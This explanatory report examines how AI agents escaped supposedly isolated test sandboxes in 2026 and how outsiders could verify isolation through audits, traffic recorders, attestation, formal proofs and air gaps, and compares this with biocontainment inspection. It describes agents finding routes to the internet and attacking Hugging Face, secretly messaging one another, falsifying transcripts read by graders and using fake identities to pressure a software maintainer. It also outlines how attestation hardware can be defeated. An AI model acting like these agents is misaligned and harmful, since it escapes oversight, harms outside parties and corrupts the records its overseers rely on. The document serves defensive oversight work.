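The decision on 27 June probably did the most harm. The responders had correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the package service to leave messages and to reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Hugging Face's systems were breached two weeks later.

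The staff's response was partly understandable, because attacks are normal in a hacking test and the alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. But another team had seen disallowed internet access a month earlier, so, as with Pirbright's drains, people knew about part of the fault before it caused harm outside. Someone with both reports would have known that the agents were attacking the same service that had already given them internet access. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

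The response on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported a flaw to the software's developer. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't understood why the messages between agents mattered, and testing resumed after two days. OpenAI brought back a rebuilt version of the service that addressed particular flaws but was still shared and still had a route to the outside, which was what had made those flaws dangerous. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment only after the July alert.

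The isolation claim was unreliable for about eight weeks, from the first successful exit on 26 May to the discovery on 20 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first but did not know who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

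OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible but is the company's own estimate. People had already received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue, so another alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

Because the discovery came late, OpenAI trained the internal research model behind most of the intrusion while the messages and the unintended internet access were still available. A later review of one of the training runs that contributed to this model found that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on, and that some of this probing was rewarded. A model trained with such a leak may therefore learn to look for others, and may keep doing so after the leak is repaired.

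Faulty tasks made matters worse. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were among these 198. Removing the unsolvable tasks wouldn't have closed the way out, but far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for it.

### Agents that were supposed to be separate

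OpenAI also intended these agents to be isolated from one another, but that isolation failed separately. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange and sent over a thousand messages.

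According to METR, the agents could leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, because the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. They didn't need to exploit an unknown flaw. The first request for help from another agent dates from 12 May, so the claim of separation was false for about ten weeks, apart from the interruption in early July.

The two failures reinforced each other. As an illustration, suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out. If the agents are truly separate, one gets out on average. If they can share what they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is

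1 − 0.999^1,000,

or about 63%, and then all 1,000 can use the same route. The average number that can get out rises from 1 to about 630. An operator who estimates the risk by testing one agent at a time will therefore get it badly wrong if the agents can communicate.

### Deliberate internet access at the AI Security Institute

The incident that AISI reported on 4 August did not involve a false claim of isolation, although it looks similar to those that did. The institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The sandbox was meant to protect the institute's own systems, and the agents did not break out of it or try to.

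AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

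AISI had misjudged how the agents would use their access. Its prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but OpenAI says the prompt didn't explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

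AISI found the problem within about three days of the first action, much faster than Irregular or OpenAI did. On 28 July its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI was partly lucky, because the monitoring wasn't designed for the evaluation. But the episode shows that an organisation can detect misuse of an open connection fairly quickly if it monitors outgoing traffic and someone stops the work when there is an alert.

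Open access also weakened the separation between agents. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. OpenAI's model reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public view. Agents could therefore leave things for one another on the public internet, as they could on OpenAI's package service.

A different kind of error appeared in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error affected the exercise's starting conditions, so it weakens the evidence about the model's ability but doesn't indicate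 that anything escaped. It also shows that a test environment can differ from its design even after an institute promises to check its tasks more carefully, as AISI had four months earlier.

### What a routine connection test would have caught

For each failure, the table shows whether a routine connection test run from the agent's own account would have caught it, and which other check would have helped.

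| Failure | Would the test have caught it? | More suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet connection at Irregular | Yes | None needed |
| Fictional target with a real website's name | No | Looking up every fictional name before each run |
| Way out through OpenAI's package service | Probably not | Tracing where the service can connect, and removing its route out |
| Messages between OpenAI's agents | No | Leaving a harmless marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another |
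| Misuse of permitted internet access at AISI | No | Limits on destinations, and live monitoring |
| Head start in AISI's December test | No | Comparing the agent's starting access with the design |

Irregular had little excuse for not running this test. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, and software can try a few addresses in seconds. The test would also have made the name collision harmless, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't attack a real website.

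OpenAI's records show that failed attempts to get past a barrier can make a repair look successful when it isn't. On 6 July, soon after the package service came back, agents tried three times to reach outside addresses through it and failed each time. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same service. The earlier attempts had failed because OpenAI had blocked the methods it knew about, but the agents then found a method it hadn't known about.

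Tracing the service's connections would have been more informative. It would have shown that a single flaw in the service might be enough to let an agent out, even though it wouldn't have revealed the unknown flaws themselves. OpenAI could then have cut the service's outside connection before restarting the tests. An agent that took control of the service would still have been inside the boundary, unless it could restore the connection or find another route.

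## What evidence of isolation an outsider can obtain

Most of the checks that would have caught the 2026 failures require access that only the operator can grant. A customer, regulator or journalist usually has much less evidence, often just a sentence in a company's report. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the one that requires the most trust in the developer.

| Evidence | What the outsider still takes on trust | Main cost to useful work |
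|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Everything, including that somebody checked | None |
| Auditor's visit | That the developer showed the right systems and complete records | Staff time and exposure of secrets |
| Traffic recorded on the auditor's equipment | That no traffic goes around the recorder | Storage and exposure of confidential traffic |
| Remote attestation | That nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that the rest of the network is as described | Special hardware, and a new approval for every update |
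| Mathematical proof about a small component | That the developer runs that component and has set it up correctly | Years of expert work |
| Visible air gap or one-way link | That there is no other link | Loss of live connections |

The ranking assumes that someone has done each job well. Some kinds of evidence also depend on others. For instance, a proof about a piece of software is of little use to an outsider without evidence that the developer's machines run that software.

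### Company statements and reviews of them

A company's statement proves only that the company has committed itself to a claim. This has some value if the claim is specific, because an employee, a customer or a victim could later contradict it. But a company can be wrong even when it is sincere. Anthropic said in September that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models had believed during their attacks. It explained that its analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

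Outside reviewers who see only a written statement can check its reasoning but not its facts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal report it reviews. If a company writes in such a report that a sandbox has no internet access, reviewers can ask how the company knows, but they can't discover an open connection.

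Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers, who work for METR, didn't change their conclusions. The veto right still weakens the evidence, because a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future.

### An auditor's visit: METR and Redwood at OpenAI

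A visiting auditor can question staff, ask for records and sometimes run tests. The best-documented visit so far took place in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems. They were investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

METR and OpenAI had planned two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' messages in May and their later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems.

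The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned repairs from the investigation. The investigation therefore provides good evidence about how the agents behaved, but almost none about whether OpenAI's sandboxes are sealed now.

The investigators couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators reported gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple text search for agents that used the main message board. Some of these were duplicates.

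To check whether this collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had pieces missing, so the collection held only a little over 90% of that activity. An isolation auditor could use the same method to compare a firewall's log with agents' transcripts. The method works best when the two records come from different parties, but here OpenAI had supplied both.

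The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth and read transcripts, but they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Most of the access METR lists is for finding out why a model misbehaved. An auditor checking isolation would need other access, including the network settings in force, an account inside the sandbox from which to try connections, and the right to choose the day of the test.

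OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the outline of the visit's scope and terms, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report. Noting them is useful because readers at least learn where something is missing.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. A laboratory inspector with a legal right of entry has less reason to worry about being invited back.

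### Who reads the evidence

The investigators had far more material than they could read. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If each had only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300.

They therefore left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. In one case it missed a large amount of data, and in another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, when an agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

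The investigators checked what they could by hand and saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but METR isn't confident that they would have noticed. An auditor could avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by running a model from another source on its own computers, if the developer let the transcripts leave its systems. Errors would remain, so a person would still need to trace the important findings back to the original record.

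OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. Such specialists can examine a network in more depth than researchers who study models. But an adviser who helps choose the improvements is not in a good position to judge them independently afterwards.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents began with broader stated terms. Anthropic allowed its employees to share confidential information and said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's employees.

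METR's list of updates, up to its entry for 5 November 2026, contains reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but no report on the incidents. The access is promising, but an outsider can't yet use it to judge whether Anthropic's environments are isolated.

METR has also made more demanding visits, in which the visitor tries to defeat a control. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. They tested monitoring, which can detect an escape but doesn't block the escape route. The same approach would suit a sandbox well, because an auditor who tries to escape doesn't have to rely on the developer's description of the boundary.

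Access on this scale creates its own security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor with employee-level access to several developers would be an attractive target, so developers have a legitimate reason to limit what an auditor can copy or take away.

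### Why the record belongs outside the boundary

The agents in OpenAI's test thought that an automated grader would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR's figure of about 7% for falsified transcripts is based on the 96 in which it found clear evidence that the agents had succeeded. In one, the agents had planted a word as a test, and a command appeared to print that word instead of the one it should have printed. All the alterations METR found were small and easy to recognise. METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher, because its search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways.

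OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors finally see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered transcripts, which OpenAI had supplied, but the two may be describing different things. METR found that agents had fed a false result into the transcript as the system was recording it, but found no agent that had managed to edit a log after the system had written it. A log can therefore be exactly as the system wrote it and still be false. Another possible explanation is that the graders and monitors read a different record.

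The message board raises a similar problem. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran it, and OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change or delete many messages, but can't rule it out. After a serious breach, when investigators most need records, the records that agents can access become less reliable.

Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, concludes that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input and protect recording systems as critical to security. He adds that today's models still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. This may change, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

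Hugging Face's records show the value of evidence from elsewhere. The company counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. It also reported the date it cut off the attackers, which matches OpenAI's transcripts. This agreement is stronger evidence than either record alone because neither company controlled the other's logs. But such evidence exists only after an agent has reached somebody else's computers.

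An auditor can protect a log from later changes without reading it. The recording system gives each entry a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that an operator can take of settings files, and includes the previous hash in the calculation:

new hash = hash of (previous hash + new entry).

If the auditor collects the latest hash every hour, nobody can alter or delete an earlier entry without creating a mismatch between the log and the auditor's hashes. The developer's secrets stay on its own machines until there is a dispute. But the method cannot detect results that were already false when the system recorded them, as they were in the 96 altered transcripts.

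### Traffic recorded on the auditor's own equipment

An auditor can get evidence of what left a sandbox by attaching a recorder to the network cable. If the cable is optical, a splitter sends a small part of the light to the recorder and lets the rest continue as usual. The auditor owns the recorder, seals it and keeps the password, so neither the agent nor the developer can edit the record without breaking into the auditor's equipment.

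The recorder shows which addresses exchanged traffic over that cable, when, and how much. Encryption hides the contents, but this matters little for a claim of "no internet access", because a single exchange with an outside address disproves it. The contents matter more for a claim that an agent can reach only approved services, because the agent could send a stolen file to one of those services and the recorder would show only a large encrypted transfer to a permitted address.

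Where a recorder is placed matters as much as whether its records can be trusted. At OpenAI, a recorder between the sandboxes and the package service would have shown agents connecting to a service they were allowed to use, while one on the service's outside connection would have shown it contacting websites that don't supply packages. The auditor therefore needs a recorder at the outer edge of the network, beyond every shared service, and preferably another next to the sandboxes to show which sandbox started each exchange.

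The auditor still has to trust that no traffic bypasses the recorder. Traffic over a second cable, a wireless card or a maintenance connection would not appear in its record. The auditor can look for such connections by walking the cable route and comparing it with the equipment in the racks, though this takes a long time in a large data centre. The auditor can also check the record against a few unannounced test connections.

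Recording everything on a busy link that carries 10 gigabits a second produces about 108 terabytes of data a day. Keeping only the addresses, times and volumes takes up far less space, exposes less of the developer's confidential work, and is enough to check whether a connection took place. The agent can carry on as normal, so collecting this kind of evidence disrupts useful work less than collecting any of the stronger kinds.

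### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation shows what software a distant machine has loaded, which an outsider can't learn from its traffic. A customer could use it, for example, to check whether a developer's server is running an approved version of a sandbox, including its firewall rules.

The process begins when the server starts. A small piece of built-in code computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the sandbox. Engineers call each hash a measurement. The hardware combines the measurements in a protected register, which software can add to but not overwrite:

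new register value = hash of (old register value + measurement of the next program).

Changing one line of a measured firewall file produces a completely different final value. A malicious program that loads later can't restore the expected value, because it would need an input that produces exactly the right hash, and no practical method for finding one is known.

The customer then sends the server a random number. The hardware signs the register value together with that number, using a secret key that is supposed never to leave the chip. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to genuine hardware. The random number keeps the server from reusing a report it saved before somebody changed the software.

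Finally, the customer's computer, called the verifier, checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the register value with the approved one. If every check passes, the customer has good evidence that the server loaded the approved software. Otherwise, the customer can refuse to send data or to accept the isolation claim.

If the developer supplies the approved value, a match shows only that the server runs whatever the developer chose. An outsider needs to read the source code, compile it independently and get the same hash. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests. It publishes the software for researchers to inspect, and its devices send requests only to servers that attest to running a published version.

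Even then, approved software can be unsafe. OpenAI's package service contained flaws unknown to the company, and attestation of the unmodified product would still have matched the approved version. Software can also change after it starts. In late June, agents added their own scripts to the running service, and a measurement taken at start-up would not have included them. Some systems keep measuring new files as they load, but an agent can still exploit a flaw in an approved program without loading anything new.

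Attestation also covers only the machine that produces the report, not a router, a shared service on another server or a second copy of the agent elsewhere. To support a claim about a whole network, the developer would have to attest every machine that can change the boundary, and the auditor would need a reliable list of those machines.

The main drawback is that any update to a measured component changes the register value, so somebody has to review and approve the new version before the system can use it. This is manageable for a small gateway that changes a few times a year, but hard for research software that engineers change every day. Developers can reduce the burden by attesting only the part that enforces the boundary, provided the unmeasured software can't change that part.

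### Physical attacks on attestation hardware

Three research projects published in the autumn of 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can cheaply defeat some of this hardware by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM*, by researchers from Belgium and Britain, broke protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50. *WireTap*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered a secret key that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports.

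*TEE.fail*, by many of the same researchers, extended the attack to a newer kind of memory and to more recent Intel and AMD protections, using equipment costing less than $1,000. The paper also showed that a forged Intel report could undermine Nvidia's attestation for the processors that run AI models. Someone with a stolen signing key can produce a report that passes the verifier's checks while the machine runs something other than what the report describes.

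Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for customers worried about remote hackers, but it is a serious gap when attestation is used to check a developer's isolation claim, because the developer is usually the one with physical access to the server.

Attestation is still useful despite these attacks. They require deliberate tampering, while the 2026 failures came from mistakes and from agents, which can't open a server case. Attestation can show an honest developer and its customers that a server has loaded the wrong configuration. An outsider who wants protection against a dishonest developer would need to add physical checks, such as seals on the servers, cameras and surprise inspections of the memory slots.

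### What a mathematical proof covers: the seL4 kernel

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a program may encounter, whereas testing covers only some of them. The best-known example for isolation is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who reported the first full proof in 2009, wrote a precise description of what the kernel should do. They then proved that its code, about 8,700 lines in the programming language C, behaves only as described, and a computer program checked every step of the proof.

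In 2013, researchers extended the proof on one type of processor to the machine code that runs, so users no longer had to trust the compiler, the program that translates the C code. Another proof that year showed that a correctly configured kernel stops information from passing between programs meant to be separate. If two AI agents ran in separate compartments on such a system, neither could read the other's memory or send it a message through the kernel unless the configuration allowed it.

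The result holds only if its assumptions do. The original proof assumed that the hardware works as described, that the start-up code and some short hand-written sections are correct, and that attached devices can't write to arbitrary parts of memory. The information-flow proof leaves out timing, so it doesn't rule out covert channels like those Lampson described. The strongest results also apply only to certain processors and configurations.

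A proof about the kernel doesn't cover the services that run on top of it. If the configuration lets an agent use a package server, a correct kernel will allow it. OpenAI's agents got out through a service they had permission to contact, so a perfect kernel wouldn't have stopped them unless someone had configured it to confine that service too.

Formal proof takes a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, and Linux, the kernel under most AI sandboxes, has thousands of times as much code. AI systems that write computer-checked proofs should reduce this work considerably, but people will still have to decide which property to prove and whether the proof's assumptions hold in a particular building. For now, it makes sense to use proof for a small component on which everything else depends, such as the program that decides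 which connections leave a cluster, and to use attestation to show that the component is actually running.

### Air gaps and one-way links

An auditor can check a physical air gap largely by looking. The auditor follows each cable from the computers to its other end, confirms that none leaves the enclosed area except for power and cooling controls that the auditor has examined, and checks for wireless equipment. If the inspection is complete and finds no other connection, there is no ordinary network route out, whatever the software settings are. Attestation reports and firewall rules can't provide the same assurance because they depend on software behaving properly.

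The auditor must still trust that nobody adds a cable after the visit or carries an infected storage device out. Seals, cameras and a written record of every item that crosses the boundary can reduce those risks. Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers through sound, heat and faint radio signals. These channels are usually slow and need a receiver nearby.

An air gap also removes every live connection, and it has to enclose the hardware that runs the model. That may mean one locked room for a small model, but a whole cluster for a leading developer's largest model, with thousands of cables to trace and staff who have to carry in every update. These burdens are reasonable for a short, dangerous test but too great for most everyday research.

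A one-way link, often called a data diode, restores part of the connectivity that an air gap removes. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so the receiving side cannot send light back. An auditor can open the equipment and see this, and no change to a software setting can reverse the flow.

A one-way outward link can carry logs to the auditor's recorder while preventing anyone outside from sending commands or replies to the agent. Information can still leave through it, so the recorder should store what it receives and never forward it. A one-way inward link can deliver packages and test material while preventing the agent from sending anything back over it. If a system has both, the auditor has to check where each one ends, because any outside computer that connects the two turns them into an ordinary two-way connection.

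One-way links need special software because most internet connections rely on replies to confirm that data has arrived. The sender can instead transmit several copies. If each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three copies of a message is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion.

An isolated cluster can have a single outward link to an auditor's recorder. Numbering the messages sent over this link lets the auditor notice gaps in the log. The agent can't request a missing package during a test, so staff have to guess beforehand what it will need. This setup would still suit many cybersecurity tests, since the target machines can sit inside the boundary with the agent.

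### Laws and audit standards in December 2026

The main laws on advanced AI in California and the European Union don't require routine independent tests of whether sandboxes are isolated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside evaluators, but the developer largely decides what they examine.

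The California law gives company statements some legal weight because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly but sincerely believed its sandbox was closed might rely on that exemption, although the belief would be harder to defend as reasonable if nobody had tested the sandbox by attempting a connection.

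The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can appoint independent experts to help. This power is stronger than the one METR had at OpenAI, because the developer doesn't choose the questions. But the Commission uses it case by case, and the law doesn't require a yearly test like the one for a BSL-4 laboratory.

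*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article responding to METR's May 2026 risk report, says no US federal framework requires companies to submit to independent assessment of risks from the models they use internally. This gap matters for isolation because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and most of them used a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

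Companies can also seek certification under voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers the management of information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months to a year. A Type 2 report is much better evidence that a boundary held, but only if the auditor tested that boundary.

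The company usually chooses which systems such an audit covers. A certificate for its customer-facing product may leave out the research cluster where it tests unreleased models, so an outsider should ask for the scope and the list of controls tested as well as the certificate. Independent laboratories also certify some one-way links under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. That certificate covers only the device, so the auditor still has to check that no other cable bypasses it.

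Outsiders may also obtain evidence through the courts. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and according to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. It argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. The court has not yet tested these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal documents and sworn testimony about who knew of the earlier warnings and what checks OpenAI ran on its boundary, including matters that OpenAI kept outside METR's investigation.

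## Whether inspectability helps explain why biocontainment has lasted

Microbiologists have handled dangerous microbes inside sealed cabinets since the 1940s, and the rules have mostly become stricter. AI developers, by contrast, released chatbots that couldn't access the internet and gave them access within a few years. One possible reason is that outsiders can test a laboratory's boundary but often can't test an AI system's.

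The hypothesis is that rules for biological containment have survived partly because people other than the operator can show when a laboratory breaks them. "Survived" here means that laboratories still maintain the barriers and governments still enforce the rules, even if something occasionally gets out. Other causes may also have helped, so the question is whether containment would be noticeably weaker if only the operator could test it.

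### The case for the hypothesis

A regulator that suspends a laboratory has to justify the decision, which is much easier to do with a failed test than with a suspicion. The laboratory also learns from the test what it must do to reopen.

Tests can reassure neighbours too. Boston University finished its high-containment building in 2008 but couldn't start BSL-4 work until the city's health commission approved it in late 2017, after years of lawsuits and risk reviews. Residents had little reason to accept a promise that the waste would be safe. But the university could specify how hot the waste would get and for how long, and offer a spore test, all of which the commission could check.

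The remaining part of the argument concerns cheating. A laboratory gains by skipping a safety measure only if

money saved > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught.

Suppose new filters cost $50,000 and a suspension would cost $1 million. A laboratory then saves money on average by skipping the filters only if its chance of getting caught is below 5%. An inspector who can ask for a filter scan raises the chance well above that. If nobody can check, the chance is close to zero, and a laboratory that buys the filters has higher costs than one that only claims to have bought them.

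The safety record is consistent with the idea that inspectability has helped biocontainment last. The Federal Select Agent Program has recorded no worker deaths in a large workforce, with 8,902 people approved to work with select agents at the end of 2024. According to the American Biological Safety Association, laboratory infections have fallen even though more people now study more kinds of microbe. But better vaccines or more careful staff could have produced the same record, so the hypothesis needs tests that could count against it.

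### Containment came before outside inspection

In the United States, outside inspection began about 60 years after good containment did, so inspection was probably not the main cause of good containment.

| Year | What happened | Who could check a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | A soldier at Camp Detrick builds a prototype closed cabinet | Army staff |
| 1951 | Ventilated cabinets become common at Detrick | Army staff |
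| 1955 | Three Army laboratories hold the first biosafety conference | Army staff; only people with secret clearance may attend |
| 1984 | The government publishes a national biosafety manual | Mostly the laboratory itself, since the manual is advisory |
| 1997 | Federal rules begin to cover laboratories that ship or receive listed agents | Federal officials, for those laboratories |
| 2003 | The Federal Select Agent Program begins | Federal inspectors, for all laboratories with listed agents |

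Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, was the US Army's centre for research on biological weapons. Lab Manager's *Evolution of Biological Safety Cabinets* credits Hubert Kaempf, a soldier there, with the 1943 prototype of the biological safety cabinet. The site remained unsafe despite the prototype. *Pandora's Gamble* (Hachette Book Group, 2023) counts more than 145 confirmed infections among Detrick's laboratory workers between 1943 and 1950.

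The improvement came with the wider use of cabinets. *Safety Program at Camp Detrick, 1944 to 1953* (Wedum, 1953) lists 15 people hospitalized with laboratory infections in 1950, 28 in 1951 and 22 in 1952. Arnold Wedum, the site's safety director, left out 14 cases caused by a faulty vaccine. Infections stopped in two buildings that received full safety equipment but continued in buildings with few or no ventilated cabinets. In one of the two fully equipped buildings, the whole staff worked throughout 1952 with brucella, a bacterium that causes recurring fever, and nobody caught it.

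The buildings handled different microbes, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Barbeito and Kruse, in *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, also report that a speaker at the 1960 conference credited the fall in illness to better experimental vaccines. Vaccines may explain some of the later progress, but they don't explain what happened in 1952 well, because Detrick was already vaccinating its staff. Everyone there who had caught tularemia, another bacterial disease, had received the vaccine against it.

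Detrick's cabinets were, technically, highly inspectable. By 1955 a closed cabinet system was allowed to leak no more than a hundred-millionth of a cubic centimetre of gas a second, a rate at which one cubic centimetre takes about three years to escape. Staff tested this by filling the system with a tracer gas at slight pressure and searching the joints with a detector. Others could have repeated the test, but nobody outside the Army's program was allowed to, and Wedum's report stayed secret until 1979.

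This history fits a modest hypothesis, that inspectability helped insiders argue for better containment, but it rules out the idea that outside inspectors created good containment. Wedum's safety division had 25 to 30 people, separate from the researchers, who could test a cabinet or compare one building's infections with another's. Wedum used the comparison to argue for more cabinets, and being able to show a fault helped him even though he could show it only to his own colleagues and superiors.

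Knowledge of how to prevent laboratory infections also spread well before inspection became compulsory. The fourth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* cites a 1979 review by Robert Pike, who concluded that the knowledge and equipment to prevent most of these infections already existed. The United States had no single code of practice at the time. Some outsiders did get involved before the national manual appeared. In 1977, for example, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a committee to oversee genetic research at Harvard and MIT.

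Outside inspection may have become more important later. Detrick was a single military employer with a large safety staff, whereas high-containment work is now done in universities, companies and state laboratories that compete for money and staff. Detrick could maintain its practices by giving orders, but maintaining them across hundreds of organisations may require inspectors.

### Broken equipment and human mistakes

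Inspectors can test a fan or a filter much more easily than how carefully someone handles a needle. If inspection helps prevent accidents, equipment faults should cause fewer of them than human mistakes do.

Canada has the most useful figures because it requires every licensed laboratory to report exposures, meaning incidents in which somebody may have come into contact with a pathogen or toxin. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, analysed 361 exposures from 2016 to 2022. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, analysed another 71. Equipment looks like a small problem or a large one depending on the method of counting:

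| Method of counting | Equipment | Largest other category |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, as a share of 486 descriptions, 2016–2022 | 5% | Procedures and sharp objects, 23% each |
| Why it happened, as a share of 863 causes, 2016–2022 | 13% | Written procedures, 24% |
| Why it happened, as a share of 71 incidents, 2024 | 34% | Human factors, 62% |

Together with the other categories, the last row adds up to more than 100% because a laboratory can give several causes for one incident. In every count, equipment is a less common cause than human mistakes or bad procedures, as we would expect if the hypothesis were right. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of an older and broader set of cases with a similar result. Of 309 incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2021, 69.3% involved procedural errors by staff.

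The pattern is weak evidence, though, because several other things could produce it. A technician may make hundreds of risky hand movements in a day, while a fan only has to keep running, so needles might cause more accidents than fans even if nobody inspected the fans. To isolate the effect of inspection, a researcher would need to compare similar equipment that is and isn't inspected, and the published figures don't allow that.

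Reporting probably exaggerates the difference as well. Workers notice a needle-stick at once but can't feel a filter leaking, so some equipment faults never enter the figures. The wording of the forms may also affect the figures. In March 2018 Canada added questions with specific examples of human factors, and the share of cited causes that were human factors rose from 13% in 2017 to 22% in 2018. Balbontin and colleagues think the new questions may explain the increase. The worldwide figures also depend on what people chose to report or publish. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no existing list of such events is complete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting.

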